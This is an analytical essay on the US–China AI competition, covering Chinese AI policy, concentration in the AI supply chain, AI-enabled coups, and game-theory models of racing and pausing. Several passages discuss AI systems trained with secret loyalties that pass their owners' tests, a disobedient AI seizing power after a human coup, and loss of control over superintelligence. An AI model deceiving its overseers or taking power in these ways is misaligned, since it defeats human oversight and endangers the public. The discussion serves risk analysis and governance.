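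In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued its "AI Plus" policy. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and includes specific uses such as farm drones, elder care and virtual teachers. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of a new generation of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. None of the policy's targets for 2027, 2030 or 2035 concerns how capable the best Chinese model should be.

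The State Council does not explain what its percentage targets are percentages of, and it counts as smart devices any phones, computers, cars and wearables with AI built in. China could therefore get a long way towards 90% as people replace their phones, even if its firms don't change how they work.

Other parts of the policy closely resemble Ding's list of institutions. The State Council calls for AI teaching at every level of education, common standards, and pilot sites where companies can develop applications. It also wants more tolerance of trial and error, and encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work. Under a companion policy, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), the government plans to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", presumably as examples for other manufacturers.

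The resemblance may not be a coincidence. Ding told The Wire China that Chinese leaders up to Xi Jinping have pointed to past industrial revolutions and said that China must compete in a fourth one, driven by AI. So they think national power is at stake, even if they expect to gain it through industry.

China's current five-year plan (2026–2030) continues this approach. According to JPMorganChase's summary, the plan treats AI mainly as a way to upgrade industry and aims to integrate it across the economy, science and government. It also prioritizes self-reliance in semiconductors and computing power, and "embodied" AI such as robots and self-driving vehicles.

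China's Global AI Governance Action Plan is about international cooperation and rules. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney notes that the government launched it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the same month as the American plan. The American plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, contrary to Graylin's claim that neither plan mentions the other country.

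In its AI Plus policy a month later, the State Council described AI as an "international public good", supported the United Nations as the main forum for governing it, and promised to help poorer countries build their own AI capabilities. China would gain from keeping these promises to spread AI abroad. JPMorganChase expects it to gain political leverage and influence over technical standards if much of the developing world runs on Chinese technology.

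### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The official documents support Rendall and colleagues' view that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. But governments can publish one thing and do another, so China's conduct is better evidence.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that after the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, the Chinese government limited imports of it to favour Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected the next two or three years to decide the balance of power would presumably take every chip it could get. China also encourages its companies to publish their models, which would be a strange policy if it thought that sole possession of the best one would bring lasting power. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms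 race.

The import limits have another possible explanation. A government that wanted superintelligence but expected a long contest might accept a slower start in exchange for a chip industry that American sanctions could not cut off.

Some Chinese companies openly want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap in which AGI is a stage on the way to superintelligence and AI eventually improves itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's aim. Brookings treats the two men as exceptions in an industry that talks about AGI less than the American one does. They are important because both companies make widely used models and Alibaba also runs a large cloud business. But that business also gives Alibaba a commercial reason to predict high demand for computing power.

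The companies' goals may also differ from the government's. Graylin describes Chinese laboratories as fierce commercial rivals, and he claims that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025. If he is right, Beijing was not using DeepSeek to run a secret race at that time. But he adds that the Chinese state can direct companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. It recently pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them.

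China's state support for chips is only limited evidence of a race. The State Council's AI Plus policy calls for breakthroughs in AI chips, "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters and new kinds of model architecture. A country needs large clusters to train frontier models, but it also needs vast numbers of chips to run AI for more than a billion people, so the support is compatible with either goal.

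The Chinese emphasis on efficiency is just as ambiguous. Brookings attributes it partly to necessity, because Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones. It is therefore hard to tell from outside whether a company does not want to build a giant data centre or cannot. If Chinese factories produced enough chips to end the shortage, and companies used most of the new chips to serve customers, the claim that China is not racing would be much stronger.

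Outsiders cannot settle the question now because they do not know what Chinese leaders say in private, whether the armed forces have secret projects, or how companies divide their chips between training new models and running existing ones. JPMorganChase points out that neither the two governments nor their companies have much reason to disclose their progress or problems, so the state of the competition rarely becomes visible until some event exposes it. DeepSeek's release of R1 was one such event. American officials may know more than the public, since the Action Plan directs agencies to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

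On the public evidence, the Chinese state is probably not currently organising a race to superintelligence, although some leading Chinese companies want to develop it. The state's intentions could change faster than its industries, and the chips, engineers and data centres that China is acquiring to spread the use of AI would also be useful in a race.

### Who is ahead at what

The United States leads in spending on computing power and in the quality of its best models, both of which matter mainly for who will be first. JPMorganChase's research arm estimates that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. By early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced plans to spend a combined $650 billion that year, according to Brookings, and they have since increased their planned spending.

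In February 2025, Alibaba announced plans to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, and it later said it would spend more. At the announced rates, the four American companies would each spend, on average, about nine times as much per year as Alibaba had planned. This compares companies rather than countries, but Graylin, who thinks American strategy is misguided, agrees that China is building only a fraction as much infrastructure as the United States. Some of the American spending also supports diffusion, because the same data centres run models for customers.

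JPMorganChase considers hardware the clearest American advantage, while China has the advantage in energy. China generated more than 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, which is more than the United States, the European Union and India combined, according to *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026). Electricity does not make up for missing chips, but it would let China build data centres quickly once it had the chips.

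JPMorganChase judged in May 2026 that the United States still had the most advanced AI models, while DeepSeek's V4 outperformed American open-weight models. Part of the Chinese models' performance may come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported that others did this with their models. Distillation can bring a company close to the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake it. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of China's success, because Chinese laboratories also publish real innovations.

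Chinese models do better in popularity rankings. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, were Chinese, according to Graylin. He says recent Chinese models are about a tenth of the price of leading American ones, and that Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than 700 million times.

Such download figures are better evidence of China's influence on other countries' technology than of AI adoption in China, though people often take them as evidence that China is winning at diffusion. They show who made a model, whereas Ding's theory is about where people use it. Airbnb's customer service, for example, relies heavily on Qwen, according to its chief executive, but any gain in productivity there belongs to an American company.

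There is plenty of evidence about AI use in China, but its quality varies. Graylin reports that more than 100 million people use ByteDance's Doubao chatbot every day. Klaassen and McDonald report that DeepSeek's AI has reached 260 hospitals, that China has 18 fully automated port terminals, and that it deploys more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. They conclude that China may be years ahead in deployment. However, many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and contain little AI, and 260 hospitals is a small share of the tens of thousands in China.

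The share of firms that use AI would be a more direct measure. Klaassen and McDonald put it at 40% for the United States and Europe, but they cite no source and give no figure for China. The US Census Bureau, which regularly surveys American firms about AI, has found a much lower share. The results depend heavily on whether a survey counts a company where one employee uses a chatbot or only a company that has reorganised its work. Much American use still seems shallow, since JPMorganChase finds that the productivity gains investors are counting on have not yet appeared in the economy as a whole, a delay that Ding's theory would predict.

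Public attitudes towards AI favour China. In a 2025 poll by the communications firm Edelman, which Klaassen and McDonald cite, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States and other Western democracies. Trust should make adoption easier, but it is not a measure of adoption.

The evidence for an American lead at the frontier is much better than the evidence for a Chinese lead in diffusion. Ding argued in a 2023 paper that analysts overrated China's technological power, because the country was worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. The State Council issued AI Plus two years later and may have set such high adoption targets because it saw the same weakness.

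## Who would hold the power: companies, governments or small groups

A country can lead the world in AI while most of its people have no say in what the AI does. An elected government might make those decisions, or three or four companies, or a handful of people at the top of one company. The prize argument assumes that few actors will control advanced AI and that it matters greatly which state does. Both premises depend on which of these groups makes the decisions.

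### Three levels of control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They also point out that control is relative, since one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. Concentration of control is the degree to which few firms, states or persons decide what the most capable AI does. It can occur at three levels:

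- Between states: one or two countries have most of the most capable AI.
- Between firms: a few companies own it, whichever country they are in.
- Between persons: a few people inside a state or firm can decide what the AI does without anyone else's agreement.

The "we" in "we must win" covers both a country and its people, but a country can win the contest between states while its citizens lose out to a few people at home. The Soviet Union came out of the Second World War as one of the world's two strongest powers, yet its citizens still could not remove Stalin or safely criticise him.

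### How concentrated the industry is

The evidence about states and firms is fairly good. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures the layers of AI's supply chain, from metals to models, on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500 (4 × 25²). US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score.

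| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by usage | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
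| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

High-bandwidth memory is fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and packaging joins the two into a working unit. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest circuits. Gallium is a metal used in some chips. Akimitsu gives only the leader's share for a few steps. For example, one firm sells about 86% of AI chips, which would put the index at 7,400 or more by the same formula.

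The figures date from July 2026 and vary in quality, from official statistics on minerals to analysts' estimates for several steps in chipmaking. Even so, they clearly show that concentration is modest among the companies that make models, where most of the public debate is focused, and extreme among the suppliers those companies depend on.

A few suppliers dominate the minerals through refining rather than geology. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of its cobalt, and it has about a third of the graphite reserves but processes 93% of the graphite. Akimitsu argues that new refineries struggle to compete because they need guaranteed ore and buyers, and an established rival can sell below cost until they fail. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each gave up producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. China also has two decades of experience, which lowers its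 refining costs.

He does not explain why the market for chipmaking tools is concentrated, but the reasons are probably similar. ASML, a Dutch company, and its suppliers spent decades making extreme-ultraviolet lithography work, and a challenger would have to repeat much of that work to serve a handful of customers. A new model developer, by contrast, can rent computing power and read many of its competitors' methods.

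A monopoly over a cheap ingredient gives its owner little power to raise the price of the finished product. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold increase in its price would make the chip less than 1% more expensive. Cutting off the supply would do more damage, because a manufacturer that needs gallium cannot make the chip without it. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

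A supplier that refuses to sell tools or metals can stop next year's chips, but it cannot affect a data centre that is already running. Most layers of the supply chain have few suppliers, but these are spread across several countries, so no single state controls the whole chain. The Netherlands has the lithography monopoly, Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips, two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, and China refines the metals.

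### What the figures for models leave out

The low score for models is less reassuring than it looks. Akimitsu based it on usage on a single platform, OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of activity in July 2026. The developer of an open-weight model may have very little control over how people use it, even if its share of usage is large. Usage also doesn't show who has the best model, so the index would be the same if one company had an unreleased system far ahead of everyone else's.

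The model layer is highly concentrated by country. Akimitsu calculates a concentration index of 2,977 for 2023 and 5,539 for 2026, based on the nationality of the organisations producing frontier models. The 2026 figure is unreliable because it covers only 23 models released up to July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models he counts and American ones released 68. Those two shares alone give an index of about 4,000, more than twice the threshold for high concentration.

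The premise that few actors will control advanced AI is therefore well supported for states and hardware makers. It is less well supported for model developers, although that could change quickly if the leading developers stopped releasing their best work. These figures don't measure how many people inside a company or government make the decisions.

### The check that AI workers could remove

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. But some of the soldiers and security officers they were counting on refused to attack the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

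*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI workers could remove this check. A person who could replace soldiers, police and officials with obedient machines would not have to persuade anybody. The report argues that this could happen even in an established democracy, and identifies three risk factors.

AI could help one person or a small group take power in three ways. The first is open loyalty to a single person, as when a head of government replaces staff with AI systems that obey no one else. The second is secret loyalty, where somebody at a developer might train a system that appears to serve its owners, and passes their tests, but really serves someone else. The third is exclusive access, where a few people might have sole use of AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking, and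 use it to gain power until nobody could stop them. Exclusive access is the closest to current practice, since developers already use models internally that outsiders cannot, though that is not evidence that anyone is misusing them.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to make rules against helping with a coup, enforce them even on their own executives, and let auditors look for secret loyalties. They also want developers to share their best systems with several institutions, so that no small group has sole access to them. They want governments to require the AI they use to obey the law, oversee the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Buying from multiple suppliers would be difficult if a country had only one national project.

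One objection is that this would take a long time, because an army cannot replace its soldiers until somebody builds, tests and buys the robots, and the public would probably notice. But a leader may need to replace only enough people that it no longer matters if the rest refuse. Governments will also decide whom such systems obey when they place the first orders, which may be years before the systems are dangerous.

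A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, in a thread on the LessWrong forum, argues that a person who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI, because no people are left in place to control it. A successful human coup would thus be evidence that developers had learned to make AI obey, but an attempt could make it easy for a disobedient AI to take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but people who attempt coups are not usually careful, since failure can mean prison or death.

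The safeguards have a weakness that seems harder to fix. An AI system must recognise a coup to refuse to help with it. A president who sends troops into the capital may be overthrowing the constitution or defending it, and both sides will claim to be defending it. Somebody must write the rules the system applies in such a case, and that person gains some of the power the rules were meant to spread. Many cases are clearer, however, and a system could refuse to cancel an election or to conceal its orders from a court without settling any deep constitutional question.

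Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the evidence is mostly expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. Those with relevant expertise put the chance of catastrophic harm from "power centralization" by 2030 at 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 25%. Their estimate was 11% if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks.

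The 18% figure covers more than dictatorship. The category included unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, as did the global collapse of democracy. Even so, 23.5% of the experts chose this category as one of their three greatest concerns, more than chose any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks.

Saeri and colleagues also discuss how power could become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. People have influence partly because economies need their labour and governments need their consent. As AI replaces them at work, strikes and consumer boycotts lose force, and votes may lose some too. The few who own the AI could end up with most of the power without anyone breaking the law.

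### The case that democracies must lead

In his chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner makes the best-known argument that it matters greatly which state wins. He argues that no dictatorship has been permanent so far, but that superintelligence could remove nearly everything that has threatened dictators. Robot police and soldiers would obey perfectly, ending coups and popular uprisings, and AI could check every citizen for signs of dissent. He admits that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, but he thinks its record, including the detention of about a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong, makes the risk too great to take.

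He prefers democracy because, he says, he does not know which values are right, so societies need ways to find and correct their mistakes, which a permanent dictatorship would lack. This reason is more modest than his title because it does not depend on Western values being superior. It is a good argument, and someone who rejects the rest of the prize argument could still accept it.

But it counts against any permanent ruler, including one who began as a democratic leader. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it, and he places his hopes in the framers of the American constitution. The danger he describes in China is an army that no longer needs anyone's consent. Davidson and his co-authors describe the same danger in democracies, and an American president with such an army would also be free of that restraint.

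Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, according to EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024). In it, he proposes that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chain and gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. The coalition would use this lead to achieve military superiority, while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it.

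A coalition is attractive because several governments would have to agree. The strength of this check depends on what each member controls. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could block the next generation of chips, but they could do little about how the US government used a model already running in an American data centre. It is also unclear whether such a coalition will form. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviews Aschenbrenner's forecasts and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

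Both advocates have a stake in the matter. Amodei runs a company that would supply the coalition, and Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Their arguments could still be right. But in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei finds it deeply unclear whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI would bring.

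### Critics of the coalition, and what a race does to democracy

A writer in Current Affairs, an American political magazine, attacks the coalition idea as a simplistic division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. In the writer's view, Amodei is handing a terrible power to the world's most lethal military under a president who had just invaded a sovereign country. The essay is a polemic, and it does not show that an authoritarian state would use the power better. But it does identify a gap in the argument for a coalition, since particular leaders will make the decisions, not "the democracies" as a whole, and some leaders will be worse than others.

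In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), MIT physicist Max Tegmark argues that the coalition strategy is against American interests whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, because the only winners of an AGI race between the United States and China would be machines. If he is right, it hardly matters which state builds AGI first, since neither would control it. Premise 4 requires the winner to control the AI, and advocates of the race usually take that for granted.

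A country that won the race and controlled its AI might still have damaged its own democracy. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, lists this among the dangers of racing. A government in a race has reasons to keep its work secret, leave decisions to a few people and treat delay as a threat to the nation. Courts, legislatures and journalists depend on information and time, so these pressures weaken them first.

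The Manhattan Project shows how far a national project can weaken checks on the executive, even in a democracy. Congress funded it, though most members did not know what it was. When Harry Truman, who led a Senate inquiry into defence spending, asked about one of the project's sites, the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Some of the checks came back after the war, when Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission, but American presidents still have sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons.

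It still matters which state wins. A democracy starts with many more people who can refuse an order or remove a leader, and some of them might still be there at the end. But even if the premise is true, racing can still be a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an authoritarian winner would certainly impose permanent rule by a few, while a democratic winner would do so with a probability of 10% if it had been careful and 30% if it had raced.

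If racing raises the democracy's chance of winning from 70% to 80%, the overall chance of permanent rule by a few rises from 37% to 44%, but if the democracy's chance would otherwise be only 50%, racing lowers the overall chance from 55% to 44%. Nobody knows the true numbers, and advocates and critics of the race can disagree about them even when they agree about dictatorship.

### One system, four holders

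If a superintelligent system did whatever its authorised holder told it to do, the holder could order it to collect compromising information on every judge, journalist and legislator who might get in the way. There might be no one in a position to refuse the order.

If a chief executive holds the power, the company's directors could dismiss them. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff had more power than the board because the company could not operate without them. Staff might also use that power to stop a chief executive, but a company whose AI did most of the work could ignore them. Outside the company, a court could intervene or a cloud provider could cut off its computing, if somebody told them what the chief executive had ordered.

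More people have a legal right to refuse a president than a chief executive. Judges can rule against a president's order, Congress can withhold money, and officials can decline to carry the order out. But a judge has to wait for someone to sue, the president's party may control Congress, and the AI system would replace the officials. A president can also classify the whole operation, which a chief executive cannot do.

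A legislature would be by far the hardest of the four to capture secretly. The order would need a majority, and the opposition would hear about it immediately. But several hundred people cannot supervise a system that acts in seconds. They would have to delegate supervision to a committee or to the president, which would remove most of this protection. Chin and colleagues note that a group also loses control when its members cannot come together to choose goals. A majority might also vote to use the system against a minority.

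If an international board proposed action against a member country, that country's representative would object, and under a unanimity rule the objection would block the proposal. Such a rule might also mean that the board agreed on very little. Any jointly owned project must also house its computers in some country, whose government could send soldiers to the data centre and take sole control within hours.

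The legal holder matters less than it first seems, because a refusal only helps if the person refusing learns of the order in time and the system then stops. Requiring two independent bodies to approve every major order, with a record that both can read, would offer some protection under any of the four holders. The system could also refuse orders itself, as Davidson and his co-authors want. This is the only check that would work as fast as the system does, but it would be only as trustworthy as the people who trained the system.

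### Spreading it widely

The obvious alternative is to let nearly everyone have the technology. Developers could publish the weights of their best models, so that no government or company could use AI against people who had nothing comparable.

Wider access to transformative AI increases the number of people who could misuse it. Suppose each holder has an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With three holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 0.3%, and with a thousand it is about 63%. Aschenbrenner worries particularly about states such as North Korea. The US government believes North Korea has a biological weapons programme, which may be held back mainly by a shortage of top scientists. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Better defences, perhaps built with the same AI, would reduce the risk, but they would have to be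 ready before an attack.

The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed saw no clear difference in risk between AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks and power centralization. They put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for power centralization, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimates were 12% and 11%.

Publishing model weights may also spread power less than its supporters hope, because the chips would still belong to a few organisations. An organisation with a thousand times as many chips as another can run roughly a thousand times as many AI workers on the same model. A small group might need only a few copies to design a dangerous pathogen, but a few copies would not enable a town council to resist a government running millions. Publishing weights could therefore spread the ability to do harm much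 faster than the ability to resist a powerful state.

Giving several institutions supervised access to the best systems avoids part of this problem. Courts, legislatures, opposition parties and outside auditors could each have enough computing power to use these systems to check what the government and the developers were doing, while the weights stayed under guard. Whoever guarded the weights could still cut these institutions off, so they would need a legal right to access and more than one supplier.

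## What turns competition into a race, and what racing does to safety

Courts, legislatures and auditors can check an AI system only if its developer gives them time, and a developer that fears a rival has a reason to withhold it. The last premise of the prize argument is that a state does better by racing than by agreeing on limits. Whether that is true depends on how much a race would reduce safety, and on whether a state that held back would be any safer.

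### When competition becomes a race

Competition often makes products safer. An airline that skipped inspections, for example, would lose its passengers and then its licence. A race is a competition in which each side gives up safety or other goods for speed because it fears the other will finish first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a race needs a finish line. Countries do not race for GDP, for example, because no level of output ends the contest. For AI, they take the finish line to be a decisive strategic advantage. If nobody can get one, countries could compete over AI for decades without racing in this sense.

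In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to each other, and the race may have no finish. A security dilemma can lead to an arms race, for example if a government builds data centres to defend itself against cyberattacks and its neighbour, fearing an attack, builds more. Companies can race without a security dilemma because they want customers and investors.

Racing is the problem when a developer skips a safety test that it would have run if it had no rivals. If it would have skipped the test anyway to save money, an agreement with its rivals would not help.

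### How a close rival lowers safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early mathematical model of the problem. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities describe each team:

- Capability (c) is how good the team is at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and an upper limit, μ.
- Safety (s) is how many precautions the team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team chooses this.
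- Enmity (e) is how much the team minds another team succeeding, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it minds a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

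Each team cuts its precautions until the added risk from a further small cut would offset the added chance of winning. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the equilibrium level of safety is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the level of enmity between them, and capabilities range from 0 to μ. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

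If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it can only be as careful as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If it took more precautions, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. With half the enmity, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.6.

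The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, capability 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, capability 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, capability 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, capability 0 to 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

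Disaster is less likely when there is less enmity between teams. It is also less likely when their capabilities vary more widely, because cutting corners then seldom changes who wins. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand relative to one another, because they can't tell whether skimping on safety would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close risks losing its lead if it is cautious.

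This is a poor argument for secrecy, though. The second row shows that when teams mind losing less, full information for everyone can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. And their model assumes that every team is racing, so it leaves out the possibility that a team discovers its rival isn't.

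The percentages mean little, because capability and safety are measured on the same invented scale. But some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players who were ahead chose unsafe development less often, while those who were behind had stronger incentives to take risks. Unsafe choices could also spread as players responded to each other, and they persisted even when the risk to the players themselves was high. The players were volunteers in a game, and their situation differs considerably from that of a cabinet deciding whether to delay a national project.

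### Would a state stop if its rival did?

Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike from outside, since both can end with everyone racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. A promise to stop is worthless unless somebody enforces it, because each side gains by breaking it. In a trust game, each side wants to race only if the other does, so two sides that trust each other enough can stop, and neither has a reason to cheat.

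Which of these describes AI depends largely on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with a model of two states that can race or pause. In a simplified version with illustrative numbers, two equally capable states each decide whether to race. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI causes a catastrophe for both. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely 0, and a catastrophe −C. If both states make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a state that races alone wins 90% of the time.

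| Choices | Average result for the state |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.765 − 0.135C |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.15C = 0.1 − 0.135C |
| Both race | 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C = 0.425 − 0.15C |

If C is 1, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. If one state pauses, the other gets 0.63 by racing and 0.5 by pausing. If one state races, the other gets about 0.28 by racing and −0.04 by pausing. So both race and get about 0.28 each, though each would get 0.5 if both paused.

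If C is 10, the states are in a trust game, where each does best by matching its rival. Racing alone gives a state about −0.59, which is worse than pausing together, so it should pause if its rival pauses. But if the rival races, racing gives about −1.08 and pausing about −1.25, so the state should race too.

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game when C is about 1.96. C must be above about 21.7 for pausing to be best even if the rival races. The second figure is so high because the rival will probably win anyway, so pausing alone reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%. The common argument that there is no point in stopping if China won't rests on the same reasoning.

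In a trust game, the danger also determines how much the states need to trust each other. If C is 3, a state should pause only if it is at least 67% sure that its rival will pause too. If C is 10, it needs to be at least 14% sure.

Now suppose that losing safely is worth 0.5, because the loser still gets cheap medicines and keeps its independence. The two thresholds fall from 1.96 and 21.7 to about 0.48 and 10.3. A government that could accept second place has good reason to pause at a level of danger that would not stop one convinced that the winner takes everything. Believing in a bigger prize makes restraint harder, even if the belief is false. A leader who agreed with the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues quote, would not consider catastrophe worse than defeat, and would race whatever the rival did.

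### When the states are not equal

The full model has four variables: the gap in capability between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of superintelligence, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build it. Depending on their values, the states end up in one of four situations:

- Safe Harmony: both pause, whatever they expect the other to do.
- Preemption: both race. This is most likely when they are almost level.
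- Trust: both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Subversion: the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

In the model, a rival may respond to a slowdown by speeding up. This possibility, called subversion, should worry anyone who wants the United States to use its lead to slow down. Uncertainty makes restraint easier, because racing is less attractive when it might not get anyone to the goal. For two equal states in a winner-take-all contest, doubling the model's measure of uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the cost at which pausing is always best from about 8.9 to about 2.2.

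*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is an unreviewed preprint, and its 15% risk is an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. In the simplified example, cutting the assumed risk to 5% raises the lower threshold from 1.96 to about 7.9. The model also assumes that a pause removes all the danger, that the states choose only once, and that each country decides as if it were one person. But a president who faces an election in two years may not weigh a catastrophe ten years away as the model assumes the United States would.

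Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would bring a stable pause closer. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order on returning to office in January 2025, so concern among experts and voters doesn't reliably lead to policy.

### The case against racing

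In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and want above all to survive. They argue from these assumptions that racing is self-defeating.

A government that knows a rival's project would put it at the rival's mercy has a reason to sabotage or attack the project before it is finished. The United States could avoid this if its adversaries had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then they would not be racing. It could also avoid this if its progress were hidden from them, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Adversaries that expected to win could hold back too, but they would have to be close enough to leave the Americans little time for caution.

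The next danger is losing control of the AI. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of its owner. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that it is more likely if the prize is real. Only very rapid progress could put one state decisively ahead of the others, and rapid progress leaves the least time to learn how to control each new system. Even if a state avoided both dangers, the people running the project might take control of the country.

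They conclude that the situation is a trust game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think even imperfect verification could sustain an agreement.

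The disputable number in the table is the 2 for winning alone. A government that trusted its own engineers might put that value at 12, which would make the table a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if it does not, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. Such a government would go ahead. It would hold back only if doing so could get the risk from China below 10%, so much of the disagreement about racing is about how far China's choices depend on America's.

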